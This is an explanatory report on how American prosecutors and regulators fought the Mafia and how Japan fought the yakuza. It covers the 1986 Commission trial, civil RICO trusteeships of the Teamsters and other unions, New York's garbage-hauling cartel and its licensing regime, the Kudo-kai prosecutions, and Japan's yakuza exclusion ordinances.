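The demands were part of a larger scheme. The Commission reserved concrete contracts worth between $2 million and $15 million for a group of contractors it had chosen, known as the Concrete Club. In return, the company that got a contract paid the Commission 2 percent of its value, or between $40,000 and $300,000.

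On a $10 million contract, the company that the Commission had picked would pay it $200,000. If honest bidding would have brought the price down to $9 million, the company would collect an extra $1 million at the developer's expense and keep $800,000 after paying the Commission. It therefore had little reason to go to the police. A contractor who objected had to deal with Scopo, who could cause trouble with the workforce, and delays are especially expensive with concrete because it sets within hours.

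These figures for the honest price are invented, but they illustrate why investigators needed microphones. The contractors were partly victims and beneficiaries, and the developers who overpaid might never have learned of the 2 percent.

The scheme was also unusually good evidence against several bosses at once. The concrete payments came from a business that the families ran together, so proof of the scheme connected their leaders. A murder that a boss orders inside his own family provides little evidence about the other families.

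### The Commission on trial

On February 25, 1985, a federal grand jury in Manhattan indicted nine men as leaders or members of the New York families. Rudolph Giuliani, who had left a senior Justice Department post in 1983 to become the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, brought the case as *United States v. Salerno*. Prosecutors later added other defendants, including the Colombo boss, Carmine Persico. The trial opened in September 1986, though some accounts mistakenly give the indictment date as its start.

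The indictment named the Commission as the RICO enterprise and charged that the defendants had run its affairs through extortion, murder and other crimes. This put leaders of rival families on trial together. Prosecutors also brought separate cases in which the enterprise was a single family. In one of these, according to a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court, a jury convicted Persico and members of his crime family of racketeering, and also convicted him of conspiring to extort money from concrete firms. Extortion of concrete firms therefore counted against him both as the head of a family and as a member of the Commission.

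The Commission trial convicted the bosses of three of the five families, as Williams correctly told the Senate, though it is often said to have convicted all five.

| Boss charged | Family | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthony Salerno | Genovese | Convicted, 100 years |
| Anthony Corallo | Lucchese | Convicted, 100 years |
| Carmine Persico | Colombo | Convicted, 100 years |
| Paul Castellano | Gambino | Shot dead on December 16, 1985, before the trial |
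| Philip Rastelli | Bonanno | Removed from the case and convicted separately of labor racketeering |

Castellano's underboss, Aniello Dellacroce, had died of cancer two weeks before him, so no Gambino leader faced the jury. Jacobs and colleagues write that the case prosecuted the heads of four families together, perhaps referring to the original indictment, which named four bosses and did not yet include Persico.

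Prosecutors had to prove that the Commission existed, which gave them a reason to tell the jury its history. Angelo Lonardo, a former underboss of the Cleveland family, described it at length. Aladena Fratianno, once acting boss in Los Angeles, also testified, as did Pistone. Before the 1980s only Joseph Valachi had broken the oath in public, and he had spoken to a Senate committee, not at a criminal trial. Members became more willing to testify partly because of the Witness Security Program, which Congress created in 1970. The US Marshals Service guarded witnesses before and during a trial, protected them in prison, and afterward gave them new names, homes and jobs.

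When the defense lawyers heard the recordings, they thought their clients had little chance and asked about a plea bargain. Giuliani insisted on guilty pleas to the most serious charges, which would almost certainly have meant dying in prison. The lawyers then proposed to admit that the Mafia and the Commission existed and to argue that belonging to them was not a crime. Their clients objected that this would violate the code of silence, but gave in on condition that they would not have to say it themselves.

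Samuel Dawson, who represented the Lucchese underboss, Salvatore Santoro, told the jurors that the Mafia existed and had members. He asked whether they could accept that a member had not necessarily committed the crimes in the indictment. He was right about the law, but he had conceded that there was an enterprise, and the jury had heard recordings of Scopo asking contractors for money.

After six days of deliberation, the jury convicted all eight remaining defendants on November 19, 1986. On January 13, 1987, Judge Richard Owen sentenced seven of them to 100 years in prison. RICO's maximums for racketeering and conspiracy accounted for 40 of those years. The other 60 had to come from the underlying crimes, which a judge can punish separately. Extortion carries up to 20 years per count, so three consecutive terms would be enough. Jacobs and colleagues put the bosses' maximum sentence for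 taking the concrete payments at 300 years.

The eighth man, Anthony Indelicato, was a Bonanno captain whose conviction rested on the 1979 murder of that family's leader, Carmine Galante. Accounts differ on whether his sentence was 40 or 45 years. Forty is probably right, because he was charged with the two racketeering counts, which together carried a maximum of 40 years. He left prison in 1998.

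Scopo, a soldier, got the same 100 years as the three bosses, Salerno, Corallo and Persico. All four died in custody, Persico last, in 2019. Of the seven men given that sentence, only the Lucchese adviser, Christopher Furnari, lived to be released, in 2014.

### Convictions across the country

Prosecutors brought similar cases elsewhere. In the "Pizza Connection" case, they convicted 17 people over heroin trafficking between Sicily and the United States, and hired actors to read hundreds of transcripts of recorded conversations to the jury. Investigations in Chicago and Kansas City into the Mafia's hidden ownership of Las Vegas casinos led to the convictions of leaders from Milwaukee and Cleveland and members of the Chicago family.

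Williams told the Senate that the government had indicted more than 2,500 members and associates between 1983 and 1986. Jacobs and colleagues note that this might be a count of charges, many of them against the same people. They find 2,500 different members implausible, because that would be most of the membership, but think the number could be right if it includes associates. Although the figure is larger than the FBI's estimate of 2,000 members at the time, it can't mean that the government prosecuted the whole Mafia.

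The count of bosses is firmer because Williams named them. He listed 16 convicted bosses from 15 of the country's 25 families, including four from New York and two successive leaders of the Kansas City family. He presented them alongside the indictments of 1983 to 1986, but a few were convicted earlier, including James Licavoli of Cleveland in 1982. In 1988 the FBI's director, William Sessions, gave senators a total since 1981 of 19 bosses, 13 underbosses and 43 captains.

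Investigators told Williams's office that the convictions had damaged the families in several ways. Many families lost several leaders at once and had to promote soldiers who were used to threatening people. These men often lacked the contacts and patience to corrupt politicians, manage unions or keep a cartel together, so the most profitable businesses suffered most. Recruiting new soldiers was risky, because a promising recruit might be an informant or an undercover agent, and because fights over who would succeed a convicted boss made membership more dangerous. Long sentences gave members a reason to testify against one another, and each betrayal made the remaining members trust each other less. A 1984 law that let judges jail more defendants before trial also gave members a reason to testify, since a man free on bail could delay his case for a long time and keep working.

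Most of the people who described these effects were agents and prosecutors, who had an interest in believing their work was succeeding. Their account is still believable, because it explains why some businesses would suffer more than others, and a growing number of senior members did testify. But Williams acknowledged that the effects were hard to judge, and Jacobs and colleagues found no systematic data on whether new men were filling the empty positions. They also warn that court records give a top-down view, because prosecutors choose the witnesses and tend to emphasize the families' power and efficiency.

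### A front boss, a bribed juror and quick successors

Shortly after the Commission trial, prosecutors learned that they had probably convicted the wrong man as head of the Genovese family. Vincent Cafaro, Salerno's longtime assistant, had become an informant and told the FBI that Salerno was a front for the real boss, Vincent Gigante, and that the family had kept up this deception since 1969.

A judge's opinion reprinted by Jacobs and colleagues contains a hint of this. It quotes a recording made in November 1984 at an East Harlem social club, in which Salerno asks how the family can control a New Jersey union branch now that its leaders are out of office. A companion has to tell him that a Genovese captain, Matthew Ianniello, is in charge of it. A real boss could also lose track of one union, so the tape proves little on its own, but it fits Cafaro's story.

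Salerno's conviction stood because the jury had found him guilty of particular crimes that did not depend on his being the true boss. But the family's actual leader, Gigante, stayed free. He pretended for years to be mentally ill, and prosecutors did not convict him until 1997. The Genovese family had found an easy way to put false information into the FBI's table of organization, which was only as accurate as its sources.

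John Gotti, who became boss of the Gambino family after organizing Castellano's murder, defeated three prosecutions in a row. In 1986 a judge dismissed an assault case after the victim, a refrigerator mechanic, said in court that he could not remember who had attacked him. In March 1987, four months after the Commission verdict, a federal jury acquitted Gotti of racketeering. One juror had sold his vote for $60,000. In 1990 a state jury acquitted him of ordering the shooting of a union official. These outcomes gave him what Jacobs and colleagues call an "aura of invincibility".

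The 1987 case failed even with RICO, because the law did nothing to stop a juror from taking a bribe. By the next trial the government had better evidence and a better-protected jury. The FBI had hidden microphones in the Ravenite Social Club, where Gotti met his associates, and in an apartment upstairs where he talked privately. On one tape he said "this is gonna be a Cosa Nostra till I die". His underboss, Salvatore Gravano, agreed to testify after hearing the recordings. The court kept the jurors anonymous and housed them away from home. In April 1992 they convicted Gotti of racketeering and of Castellano's murder, among other crimes, and he spent the rest of his life in prison.

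Gravano admitted taking part in 19 murders and, in return for his testimony, received a sentence of five years. Prosecutors could defend the short sentence as necessary to convict his boss, but it meant that a man who had taken part in far more murders than most soldiers served much less time than Scopo.

A Mafia family could survive the conviction of its boss. Jacobs and colleagues list 23 bosses convicted between 1981 and 1992, with the Genovese, Lucchese, Colombo and Kansas City families each appearing twice. The Gambino family had a new boss within weeks of Castellano's death, before the Commission trial had begun. Repeatedly removing leaders seems to have worked because each replacement came from a smaller and less experienced group, and investigators already had files and informants in place. This required specialists who stayed with the work for years, but in 1989 the Justice Department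 broke up its independent organized crime strike forces and moved their work to local federal prosecutors. Many of the experienced lawyers resigned.

### Suing yakuza bosses

Japan's Supreme Court also helped make yakuza bosses pay damages for what their followers did. In November 2004 it held Yoshinori Watanabe, then head of the Yamaguchi-gumi, liable as an employer for the death of a police officer whom his followers had shot by mistake in a gang war. Under the liability rules that the Diet added to the Anti-Boryokudan Act in 2004 and 2008, victims do not have to show that the boss controlled the particular followers as an employer controls staff.

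A victim can sue without waiting for a prosecutor, but he has to take on a syndicate that may already have attacked him, and he may not be paid even if he wins.

For years bosses generally paid, because of an unwritten rule that even yakuza obeyed civil judgments. That rule may be breaking down. Tokyo Reporter's *Yakuza boss ignores ¥100 million court orders* (2026), which draws on a report in the newspaper *Nishinippon Shimbun*, describes how the Kudo-kai's leader, Satoru Nomura, ignored orders to compensate his victims, who had to have his land seized and auctioned. Lawyers fear that other victims will now see less point in risking retaliation by suing. The auction shows that courts can still seize land a boss owns in his own name, but this would be much less use against one who had put everything in the names of relatives or companies.

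### The case against the Kudo-kai's leader

In 2012 the Kudo-kai, a syndicate from Kitakyushu in Fukuoka Prefecture, became the first to receive the "especially dangerous" designation. It stood out for attacking ordinary citizens. In September 2014 Fukuoka police arrested Nomura and his second-in-command, Fumio Tanoue, and prosecutors eventually charged them over four attacks. The earliest was the fatal shooting in 1998 of a 70-year-old former head of a fisheries cooperative. In the others, a gunman wounded a retired police inspector in 2012, and attackers stabbed a nurse in 2013 and a dentist in 2014. The nurse worked at a clinic that had treated Nomura, and the dentist was a relative of the murdered man.

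Prosecutors had no recording or document in which Nomura ordered any of this. Japan's wiretap law, in force since 2000, lets police intercept telephone calls and other messages but not hide microphones in rooms or cars. Since 2018, Japanese suspects have been able to trade evidence for leniency, but not in murder cases. So the methods that had convicted Corallo and Gotti were largely unavailable.

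The prosecution relied on the chain of command instead. According to JEOC Database's *One year after the death sentence of the Kudo-kai's boss*, a page on a University of Oxford site, the syndicate's executives visited Nomura's headquarters every day, and members revered him and treated his orders as absolute. If that was true, prosecutors could argue that nobody in the syndicate would have carried out a planned attack on a citizen without his approval. The nurse's case suited this argument especially well, because Nomura had a personal connection to her and the men who attacked her apparently did not.

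The Fukuoka District Court accepted the argument for all four attacks. On August 24, 2021, it sentenced Nomura to death and Tanoue to life in prison. Tokyo Weekender reports that Nomura told the judge, "You will regret this for the rest of your life," and that he was the first senior yakuza boss to receive a death sentence.

On appeal, Tanoue admitted a role in two of the attacks, while Nomura continued to deny all four. The defense argued that the verdict lacked objectivity and rested on circumstantial evidence, according to Fukuoka Now. On March 12, 2024, the Fukuoka High Court acquitted Nomura of the 1998 killing and replaced his death sentence with life imprisonment for the other three attacks, according to *JAPAN* (2024), a report by Nessuno tocchi Caino, an Italian group that campaigns against the death penalty. The court upheld Tanoue's life sentence. It acquitted Nomura of the killing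 because the evidence did not establish that he had given instructions for the murder, according to Fukuoka Now's *Fukuoka High Court Revises Sentence for Kudo-kai Syndicate Leader to Life Imprisonment*.

The dates may help to explain the split. *特定危険指定暴力団「工藤会」のトップ 野村被告から田上被告へ交代* (2026), a report by the Fukuoka broadcaster KBC, describes the 2026 change of leader as the first in 26 years, so Nomura seems to have become the syndicate's official head in about 2000. The argument that nobody acted without the top man's approval is strong for attacks in 2012 and later, but much weaker for a killing that took place before he was the top man.

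Both men appealed to the Supreme Court, and Nomura's appeal was still pending in July 2026, almost 12 years after his arrest. The Commission case took less than two years from indictment to sentencing.

Prosecutors had an easier case against Nomura for tax evasion, because they had to show where the money went and did not need anyone to testify about an order. In February 2021 the Supreme Court upheld his three-year prison term and 80 million yen fine for evading 320 million yen in income tax. Tokyo Reporter's *Court upholds prison sentence for Kudo-kai boss over tax evasion* reports that he and another member concealed 890 million yen that underlings passed up to senior members between 2010 and 2014.

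Results against other members have been mixed. In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the appeal of Yoshitaka Matsuzaki, an executive in a Kudo-kai affiliate, which made his life sentence final. KBC's *工藤会系組幹部の無期懲役確定へ* (2026) reports that the case covered seven attacks, including the shooting of the retired inspector and the fatal shooting of a construction company's chairman in 2011. But in October 2026 the Kyoto District Court acquitted Yukio Tanaka, another executive in a Kudo-kai affiliate, of the 2013 killing of the president of the company that runs the Gyoza no Ohsho restaurant chain. Prosecutors had asked for life imprisonment, according to the Kobe Shimbun's *王将社長射殺、暴力団幹部に無罪* (2026).

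In July 2026 Fukuoka's public safety commission announced in the official gazette that Tanoue, who is appealing a life sentence, had replaced Nomura as head of the Kudo-kai. Police had concluded, partly from which members visited Nomura in detention, that he had almost no influence left. They also let an order restricting the use of his home expire, because they no longer expected the syndicate to meet there, though it had once doubled as an office. A public register of leaders makes it harder for a boss to hide behind a front man, as Gigante did from the FBI, but officials took almost 12 years after Nomura's arrest to decide that he no longer ran the syndicate.

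## Removing the Mafia from unions and industries

A Mafia family that lost its boss could keep its income, because the union officers it had installed still collected the money. According to the FBI's web page *Labor Racketeering*, archived in 2004, prosecutors had indicted four of the last eight presidents of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, without ending the Mafia's control of it.

Because those officers could call a strike, a family could also decide which companies worked. In a cartel, companies secretly agree to share out customers and keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the rest, so the agreement tends to fall apart. A family could hold a cartel together by using its control over who worked to punish any company that undercut the others.

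According to Reuter's *Regulating Rackets* (1984), Senate investigators found in 1957 that Mafia members controlled Local 813, a Teamsters branch in New York's garbage trade, and used it to discipline haulers who would not cooperate. The Mafia members also set up "whip" companies, which offered artificially low prices to take those haulers' customers. The Concrete Club depended on the same kind of power over labor.

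Sending a union president to prison did little to weaken a Mafia family's control of the union if the family could choose the next president. In 1986 a presidential commission on organized crime urged the Justice Department to sue the Teamsters' leaders and their Mafia partners under civil RICO (Jacobs and Cooperman, *Breaking the Devil's Pact*, 2011). The commission thought that criminal trials would free the union only if combined with a civil suit and outside supervision.

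### The first trusteeship: Teamsters Local 560

A civil RICO suit begins with a complaint, in which the government describes how a Mafia family took over a union and asks a judge for orders to undo the takeover. The government has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. Jacobs and Cooperman write that government lawyers could often build much of the complaint from earlier convictions of mobsters and union officials. The lawyers also named the union as a defendant so that the judge could change how it disciplined members and held elections.

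The Justice Department filed its first suit of this kind in 1982, against Local 560 in Union City, New Jersey, the largest Teamsters local in the state. The Provenzano brothers and the Genovese family had dominated it since the 1950s. After a year-long trial, U.S. District Judge Harold Ackerman ruled for the government in *United States v. Loc. 560, Intern. Bro. of Teamsters* (1984). He wrote that members kept silent for fear of murder: "To get along, one had to go along, or else." He also stressed that the evidence did not show that unions in general were corrupt.

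The court then appointed a trustee to run the local in place of its officers. The trustee removed racketeers, negotiated contracts with employers and handled workers' grievances. Edwin Stier, a former prosecutor, did the job for more than twelve years. When he held a free election, the members chose a nephew of the Provenzano brothers as their leader. Jacobs and Cooperman suggest that workers might do this because they depend on favors from corrupt officers, fear retaliation even with a secret ballot, or prefer a crook they know. The trusteeship lasted thirteen years before the court accepted that the local had reformed.

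### The national Teamsters

The national union was a much bigger target, with nearly 700 local and regional bodies. The presidential commission had found strong evidence of Mafia influence in 38 of them. The union's Central States pension fund had helped Mafia families acquire hidden stakes in Las Vegas casinos.

When the union learned that a suit was coming, it bought newspaper advertisements opposing it. 264 members of Congress signed a petition asking the attorney general to block the suit. Rudolph Giuliani's office filed it anyway on June 28, 1988. The 113-page complaint named the union and its executive board, 19 of its officers, the Commission, and 26 alleged members and associates of the Mafia.

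The union settled in March 1989, before the trial, through a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces like any other order. The government's conditions included resignations from the executive board. Judge David Edelstein appointed an investigator to bring disciplinary charges, an administrator to decide them and an officer to supervise elections. Nobody tried to run the national union as Stier ran Local 560, because contracts and grievances would have taken up all of an outsider's time.

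The decree also barred Teamsters from knowingly associating with members of organized crime. An official who kept meeting a mobster could lose his position even if nobody could prove what the two had discussed. Without this rule, a family could have replaced its own men in the union with friends who had clean records.

The union's leaders soon turned against the settlement and fought it in court. Edelstein and his officers had to issue hundreds of orders and opinions to make them comply. He also ordered anyone suing over the decree to do so in his courtroom, which stopped opponents from looking for a friendlier judge.

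Between July 1989 and November 2010, the court's officers and the review board that took over their disciplinary work in 1992 brought or recommended charges against 668 Teamsters from 138 locals. Of these, 374 were expelled or agreed to resign, including 53 local presidents. Only about 120 of the cases explicitly involved organized crime. For example, 25 people lost their membership for belonging to a Mafia family and 61 for associating with one. About 40 percent of the charges concerned stolen or misused union money. The total of 374 is therefore a better measure of corruption in the union than of the number of mobsters in it. It also leaves out officials who quit before anyone charged them.

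The decree's other remedy was to let members elect the national officers directly. Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group inside the union, had pressed the Justice Department for this, arguing that members would not re-elect criminals if they trusted the ballot. In the first direct election, in December 1991, members chose an outsider, Ron Carey. In 1996 Carey narrowly beat James P. Hoffa, the son of the union's best-known president, but investigators found that Carey's campaign had used union money. The election officer voided the result, and Hoffa won the rerun. The review board expelled Carey in 1998, and a jury later acquitted him of perjury.

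Experts disagree about how much the elections helped. Those quoted in Law360's *Election Reforms Key As Teamsters Monitorship Winds Down* (2026) considered them a key factor in keeping organized crime out. Jacobs and Cooperman are doubtful, pointing out that ordinary members have no reliable way to learn which candidates the Mafia controls, that about three-quarters did not vote for national officers, and that voters often re-elect politicians they know to be corrupt. The record mostly supports their doubts. Disciplinary cases removed hundreds of officials, while free votes gave office to a Provenzano relative in Local 560 and to Carey in the national union, though Carey's first victory showed that an outsider could win.

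In 2015 the government agreed to replace the Teamsters consent decree with an order that phased out its role over five years. During that time prosecutors could ask the court to restore the decree if the union broke the agreement, according to the Association for Union Democracy's *Teamsters Consent Decree to be phased out after 25 years*. In February 2020 the Teamsters (2020) announced the end of more than 30 years of government involvement, but independent officers continued to investigate and review corruption cases.

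Judge Loretta Preska, who had taken over the case from Edelstein, approved the removal of the investigations officer and the review officer in September 2026. The investigations officer's job ends on December 31, 2026, and the review officer's ends three years after the approval, according to FreightWaves' *Fed monitoring of Teamsters, started in the 80's, is ending*. Axios' *Teamsters, DOJ move to end federal monitorship after 37 years* (2026) reports that the review officer can still try to persuade the court that the union needs a monitor. Unless the officer succeeds, outside review will end after about 40 years.

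The Teamsters' rules still provide for direct elections, but members did not vote for president in 2026. A candidate needs 5 percent of the convention delegates' votes to reach the members' ballot. Gruenberg (2026) reports in *After 37 years, federal oversight of Teamsters ends* that the incumbent, Sean O'Brien, was the only presidential candidate to get that many, so he won automatically. Jacobs and Cooperman foresaw in 2011 that a threshold could have this effect, but they thought the union's leaders would have to raise it to 10 percent first.

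### What the trusteeships achieved

By 2011 the Justice Department had filed more than twenty civil RICO suits against unions. Jacobs and Cooperman write that all of them ended well for the government in court, but they also mention that a judge dismissed the complaint against the International Longshoremen's Association and that a revised version was still pending. The trusteeships that followed had more varied results, as a few well-documented cases show. Jacobs and Cooperman don't say how many succeeded, and they note that the government had never sponsored research on the question.

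| Union | What the outsiders could do | Duration | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teamsters Local 560, New Jersey | Run the local | 13 years | Court found it reformed |
| Cement and Concrete Workers Local 6A, New York | Run the local | 5 years | 16 of 25 officers of the local and its district council resigned after the decree |
| Roofers Local 30, Philadelphia | Supervise spending and contract talks, but not remove corrupt members | 11 years | Limited success, then a relapse |
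| National Teamsters | Discipline members and supervise elections | 37 years, with some review continuing | Mafia influence nearly gone |
| New York carpenters' district council | Oversee reforms to discipline, elections and job referrals | Since 1994 | Relapse, then new monitors |

The Roofers' decree left the existing board in office. Four years after court supervision ended, the national union took over Local 30 for eighteen months because of financial misconduct, violence and extortion at building sites. Jacobs and Cooperman blame such failures on decrees that gave monitors too little authority or money, and on monitors who were busy with other work or could not stand up to the racketeers and their lawyers. A good monitor also needed a judge willing to enforce the decree and prosecutors willing to keep returning to court.

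Local 30 fits this explanation, but the carpenters are a harder case because a strong written ban was not enough. The government sued their New York district council in 1990 and obtained a consent decree in 1994 that barred members from associating with the Mafia, much as the Teamsters' decree did. In 2009 a grand jury indicted the council's leader, Michael Forde, along with other union officials and a contractor. The court appointed a review officer in 2010 and an independent monitor in 2014. The New York City District Council of Carpenters' *Final Agreement and Order* (2026), a draft that the Justice Department approved in July, would let the council govern itself but includes an admission that the threat from organized crime "persists".

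Trusteeships had costs even where the Mafia left. The Teamsters' supervision had cost well over $100 million by the end of 2010, and the union paid nearly all of it. In recent years it cost about $4.5 million a year, or roughly $3.50 per member. Jacobs and Cooperman concede that members paid twice, first for the racketeering and then for the cleanup. They still prefer union funding to public funding, because a few hostile members of Congress could have stopped the work by refusing to fund it.

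The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, complained in a resolution during the Teamsters case that the government treated corruption in unions as systemic but corruption in companies as the work of individuals. It also objected that the Teamsters' decree had changed lawful union rules. That objection has some merit, because the decree dictated how a private organization chose its leaders. But the AFL-CIO had itself expelled the Teamsters over corruption in 1957, and decades of lawsuits against individuals had not solved the problem. Jacobs and Cooperman found that Teamsters could now criticize their leaders without fear of violence, which they could not do before the suit.

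They judge that by 2011 the Teamsters had stopped being a power base for the Mafia. Mafia bosses no longer influenced who led the union, and businesses linked to the Mafia no longer got loans from the union's pension funds. But they cannot say how much of this the lawsuits caused, because hundreds of criminal cases were removing mobsters at the same time and unions were losing members anyway.

### Why New York's first garbage rules failed

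Removing a Mafia family from a union does not necessarily break up a cartel, because the companies may keep to their agreement. NYU Law's *The Consigliere of Mafia Prosecutions* quotes Jacobs as saying that the Mafia acted as "a kind of legislature, court, and police force" at New York's Fulton Fish Market. A civil RICO decree put an administrator over the market for four years, and the city later passed a law to supervise it directly.

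The city had already tried regulating its garbage haulers. From 1956, companies that collected waste from shops and offices needed a license from the Department of Consumer Affairs, which also set the maximum price. Reuter called the system "utterly ineffective" and thought it might even have helped the haulers restrict competition.

Reuter found that the haulers treated each customer as the property of whichever company had served it first. If two companies claimed the same customer, they took their records to the trade association's grievance committee, which included a Mafia member. Its rulings were mostly fair, and haulers obeyed them, probably for fear of violence. After two haulers were caught using fake ledger pages that they had scuffed to look old, the committee began asking for outside evidence such as bills.

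The price limit could not stop this arrangement. The department set the maximum price per cubic yard of waste at the average cost of hauling it plus 10.9 percent for profit, but few customers knew how many cubic yards they threw out. One company claimed to collect 213 cubic yards a month from a hotel whose owner, a former civil engineer, put the amount at 48. If the department lowered the maximum price, a hauler could exaggerate the volume a little more. Many haulers also hid cash payments, so the department's calculations relied on false accounts.

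Reuter estimated the overcharge from the prices haulers paid one another for customers, which were at least 40 times a customer's monthly bill. He assumed that a customer in a competitive market would sell for no more than ten times the monthly bill, and attributed the other 30 months of revenue to the cartel. The industry took in about $10 million a month in 1980, so the cartel was worth $300 million. If haulers expected a 12 percent annual return on that sum, they were overcharging by $36 million a year, or 30 percent of their revenue. The assumptions are rough, but Reuter chose cautious ones, so the true overcharge was probably higher.

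Prosecutors knew about the cartel too. Reuter counted 14 criminal investigations of the industry in and around the city since 1956. In 1972 the Brooklyn district attorney opened an undercover hauling company, which faced the same threats and violence as any newcomer. The investigation led to indictments of 55 companies. Most defendants pleaded guilty and paid light fines. The Department of Consumer Affairs then renewed the companies' licenses and fined them $500 a truck, less than 1 percent of what they allegedly overcharged in a year.

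Reuter thought that prosecutions could protect the cartel from competition even while they punished some of its members. Honest companies stayed out of New York because they feared violence and did not want the industry's reputation to damage their own. The country's three national waste companies had all stayed away. Each new prosecution reminded such companies of the Mafia's presence.

### Licensing that could exclude a company

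Reuter's argument assumed that the existing haulers would stay in business after each prosecution, but in the mid-1990s the city stopped allowing that. The Manhattan district attorney charged leading haulers and their trade associations in 1995, and in 1996 the city created the Trade Waste Commission, later renamed the Business Integrity Commission. The Department of Consumer Affairs had mainly watched prices, whereas the new commission investigated each company's owners and could refuse a license if it found that they lacked honesty and integrity, for example because of ties to organized crime. A hauler who lost his license could no longer pay a fine and carry on. The city also limited how long a hauler could bind a customer by contract.

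If Reuter's estimate was right, breaking the cartel should have cut bills by about 30 percent. City officials reported drops of roughly that size in the late 1990s. They had an interest in reporting success, but actual bills are better evidence than the official maximum price, which haulers had been evading for decades. Jacobs and Cooperman also credit licensing, along with prosecutions and civil suits, with greatly weakening the Mafia's hold on New York's industries. The criminal case and the new commission came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

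The commission still exists, and haulers must reapply for their licenses every two years, according to a presentation by the New York City Business Integrity Commission (2026). Laws passed in 2019 added traffic safety to the commission's powers and divided the city into 20 zones, where only companies chosen by the sanitation department may collect most business waste. The first zone opened in September 2024. Staten Island and Midtown South followed in September 2026, and as of early 2026 the city had yet to set dates for 12 others, according to the New York City Department of Sanitation's *Implementation of the Eighth and Ninth Commercial Waste Zones*.

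The zones revive a proposal from the 1980s. Williams told the Senate in 1988 that New York wanted haulers to bid for the right to serve particular districts, because customers could not freely change haulers anyway. Zones limit competition by law, so prices now depend heavily on whether companies bid honestly. The sanitation department can compare bids, which a single restaurant facing the old cartel could not do. But if the bidders colluded, customers would again have few alternatives.

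### Signs of failure

The regulators of the old garbage trade had evidence in their own files that their rules were failing. Haulers needed the Department of Consumer Affairs to approve sales of customers, and long-serving employees recalled that prices had risen from perhaps 10 times the monthly bill in the late 1950s to as much as 50 times. At 40 times, a company would pay $4,000 for a customer billed $100 a month. At the permitted profit of about $130 a year, it would need some 30 years to earn that back. Buyers must have expected to make far more, and to keep the customer for a long time.

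The sale of a company called New York Carting was an even clearer sign. The company lost its license in 1979 after a conviction for attempted bribery and larceny, and a court gave it six months to sell the business. Its trucks and other equipment were worth less than $1 million, but it sold for more than $10 million. In a competitive market, rivals could have waited for the company to close and then offered its customers a better price.

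Officials can easily miss such signs. In December 1975 the city's consumer affairs commissioner said there was no evidence that crime was still widespread in the industry and that customers seemed able to change haulers fairly easily. Reuter found that the department had neither studied the question nor checked its complaint files. A judge had ordered the Brooklyn haulers' association to dissolve, but it soon re-formed under another name, and investigators found similar overcharging in 1977 and 1982.

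In a union, the warning may come from the people hired to look for corruption. In 1999 Hoffa appointed Stier, the former trustee of Local 560, to lead an internal anti-corruption program at the Teamsters. Stier brought in Jim Kossler, who had organized the FBI's squads against the New York families. Both resigned in 2004 and accused Hoffa of blocking their investigations. The carpenters' draft order is meant to prevent such interference, and it would bar current and former members from its main oversight posts. The union could dismiss people from those posts only for good cause, and in most cases an independent integrity officer could veto the dismissal.

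A union can have few cases because it is clean or because nobody is looking hard. The Teamsters' independent officers handled only three minor cases in the two years before Judge Preska's ruling. The review officer, a retired federal judge, had also concluded that the union could detect and deal with major corruption itself. A longtime reformer told Gruenberg that the timing had more to do with O'Brien's closeness to President Trump. That could explain why the Justice Department agreed when it did, but it doesn't make the review officer's finding wrong. The better test will come after 2029, by which time the review officer is due to have left.

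In one of the first two hearings under the new disciplinary system of the carpenters' council, the hearing officer found that a member was a captain in the Genovese family and expelled him. The Mafia still had a senior man in the union some 30 years after the first decree, but this time the union's own investigators brought the case.

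## Shutting yakuza members out of ordinary business and services

American rules against dealing with the Mafia, such as the Teamsters' consent decree and New York's garbage licensing, each covered one union or industry. A Brooklyn restaurant could still legally buy from a Gambino soldier or cater his parties. Japan went much further, and since October 2011 every prefecture has had an exclusion ordinance, a local law that bars or discourages people and companies from dealing with yakuza.

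The Anti-Boryokudan Act had restricted what yakuza could demand, but a bar owner who paid them willingly broke no rule. Gendai ismedia reports that syndicates kept collecting protection money from some shops and infiltrating construction sites, and that their membership stayed at around 44,000 from 2001 to 2010. Officials therefore turned their attention to the people who paid or did business with the yakuza.

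### The 2007 guidelines

Japan's government began by advising companies, on principles that a meeting of cabinet ministers agreed in June 2007. The Ministry of Justice's *Guidelines for Enterprises to Prevent Damage Caused by Antisocial Forces* (2007) gives the reasons. Syndicates were hiding behind ordinary-looking companies and raising money through shares and real estate, so even a company that wanted nothing to do with them could end up as their customer or supplier. "Antisocial forces" is the official term for yakuza and others who use violence, threats or fraud to make money.

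The government's summary of the guidelines lists five principles. A company should respond as an organization, work with outside specialists such as police and lawyers, and cut off all relations, including ordinary trade. It should use civil and criminal law when threatened, and never make secret deals or payments.

Many companies already had ethics codes that said something similar, but the government's official commentary on the guidelines explained why these were not enough. An employee facing a gangster could be caught between the gangster's demand and a superior who wanted to settle the matter quietly. A written company rule, backed by the company's president, gave the employee a rule he could cite.

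The guidelines were not binding, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. But the commentary warned that judges might consult them when shareholders sued directors for breaching their duty of care. It cited a 2006 Supreme Court ruling that fear did not excuse directors of a sewing-machine maker who had paid an extortionist after he told them that the company's shares had passed to a buyer linked to yakuza.

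The guidelines alone achieved little outside a few industries. A government working group on the yakuza's sources of money surveyed 11,815 companies, and 3,469 replied. Only about a fifth of those had put a clause excluding yakuza in their contracts or planned to, and the share was lower among smaller companies. The share among all the companies surveyed was probably lower too, because those that had ignored the guidelines had less reason to reply. By December 2010, according to a later report by the working group, the securities industry's association had made such clauses compulsory for its members. The associations for banks and large construction companies had written model clauses and asked their members to adopt them.

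Fukuoka, the home of the Kudo-kai, introduced the first comprehensive exclusion ordinance in April 2010. Tokyo and Okinawa were the last prefectures to follow, on October 1, 2011. Tokyo's police assembled more than 100 officers from several divisions to enforce its ordinance, according to Japan Subculture Research Center's *October 1st nationwide in Japan anti yakuza laws go into effect*. In its guide, Okayama Prefecture calls the new arrangement "society versus boryokudan".

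### What counts as helping the yakuza

Tokyo's ordinance (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, 2011) rests on four principles: people should not associate with syndicates, fear them, give them money or use their services. Its central rule bans businesses from giving yakuza a "benefit", and the ban takes two forms.

The ordinance bars a business from paying a yakuza, or anyone he names, for violence or for making demands in his syndicate's name. A developer who pays a gangster to frighten tenants out of a building breaks this rule. The ordinance also bars a business from giving a benefit that it knows will help a syndicate's activities or operation, even if nobody threatens anyone. In both cases, a yakuza who knowingly accepts the benefit also breaks the ordinance.

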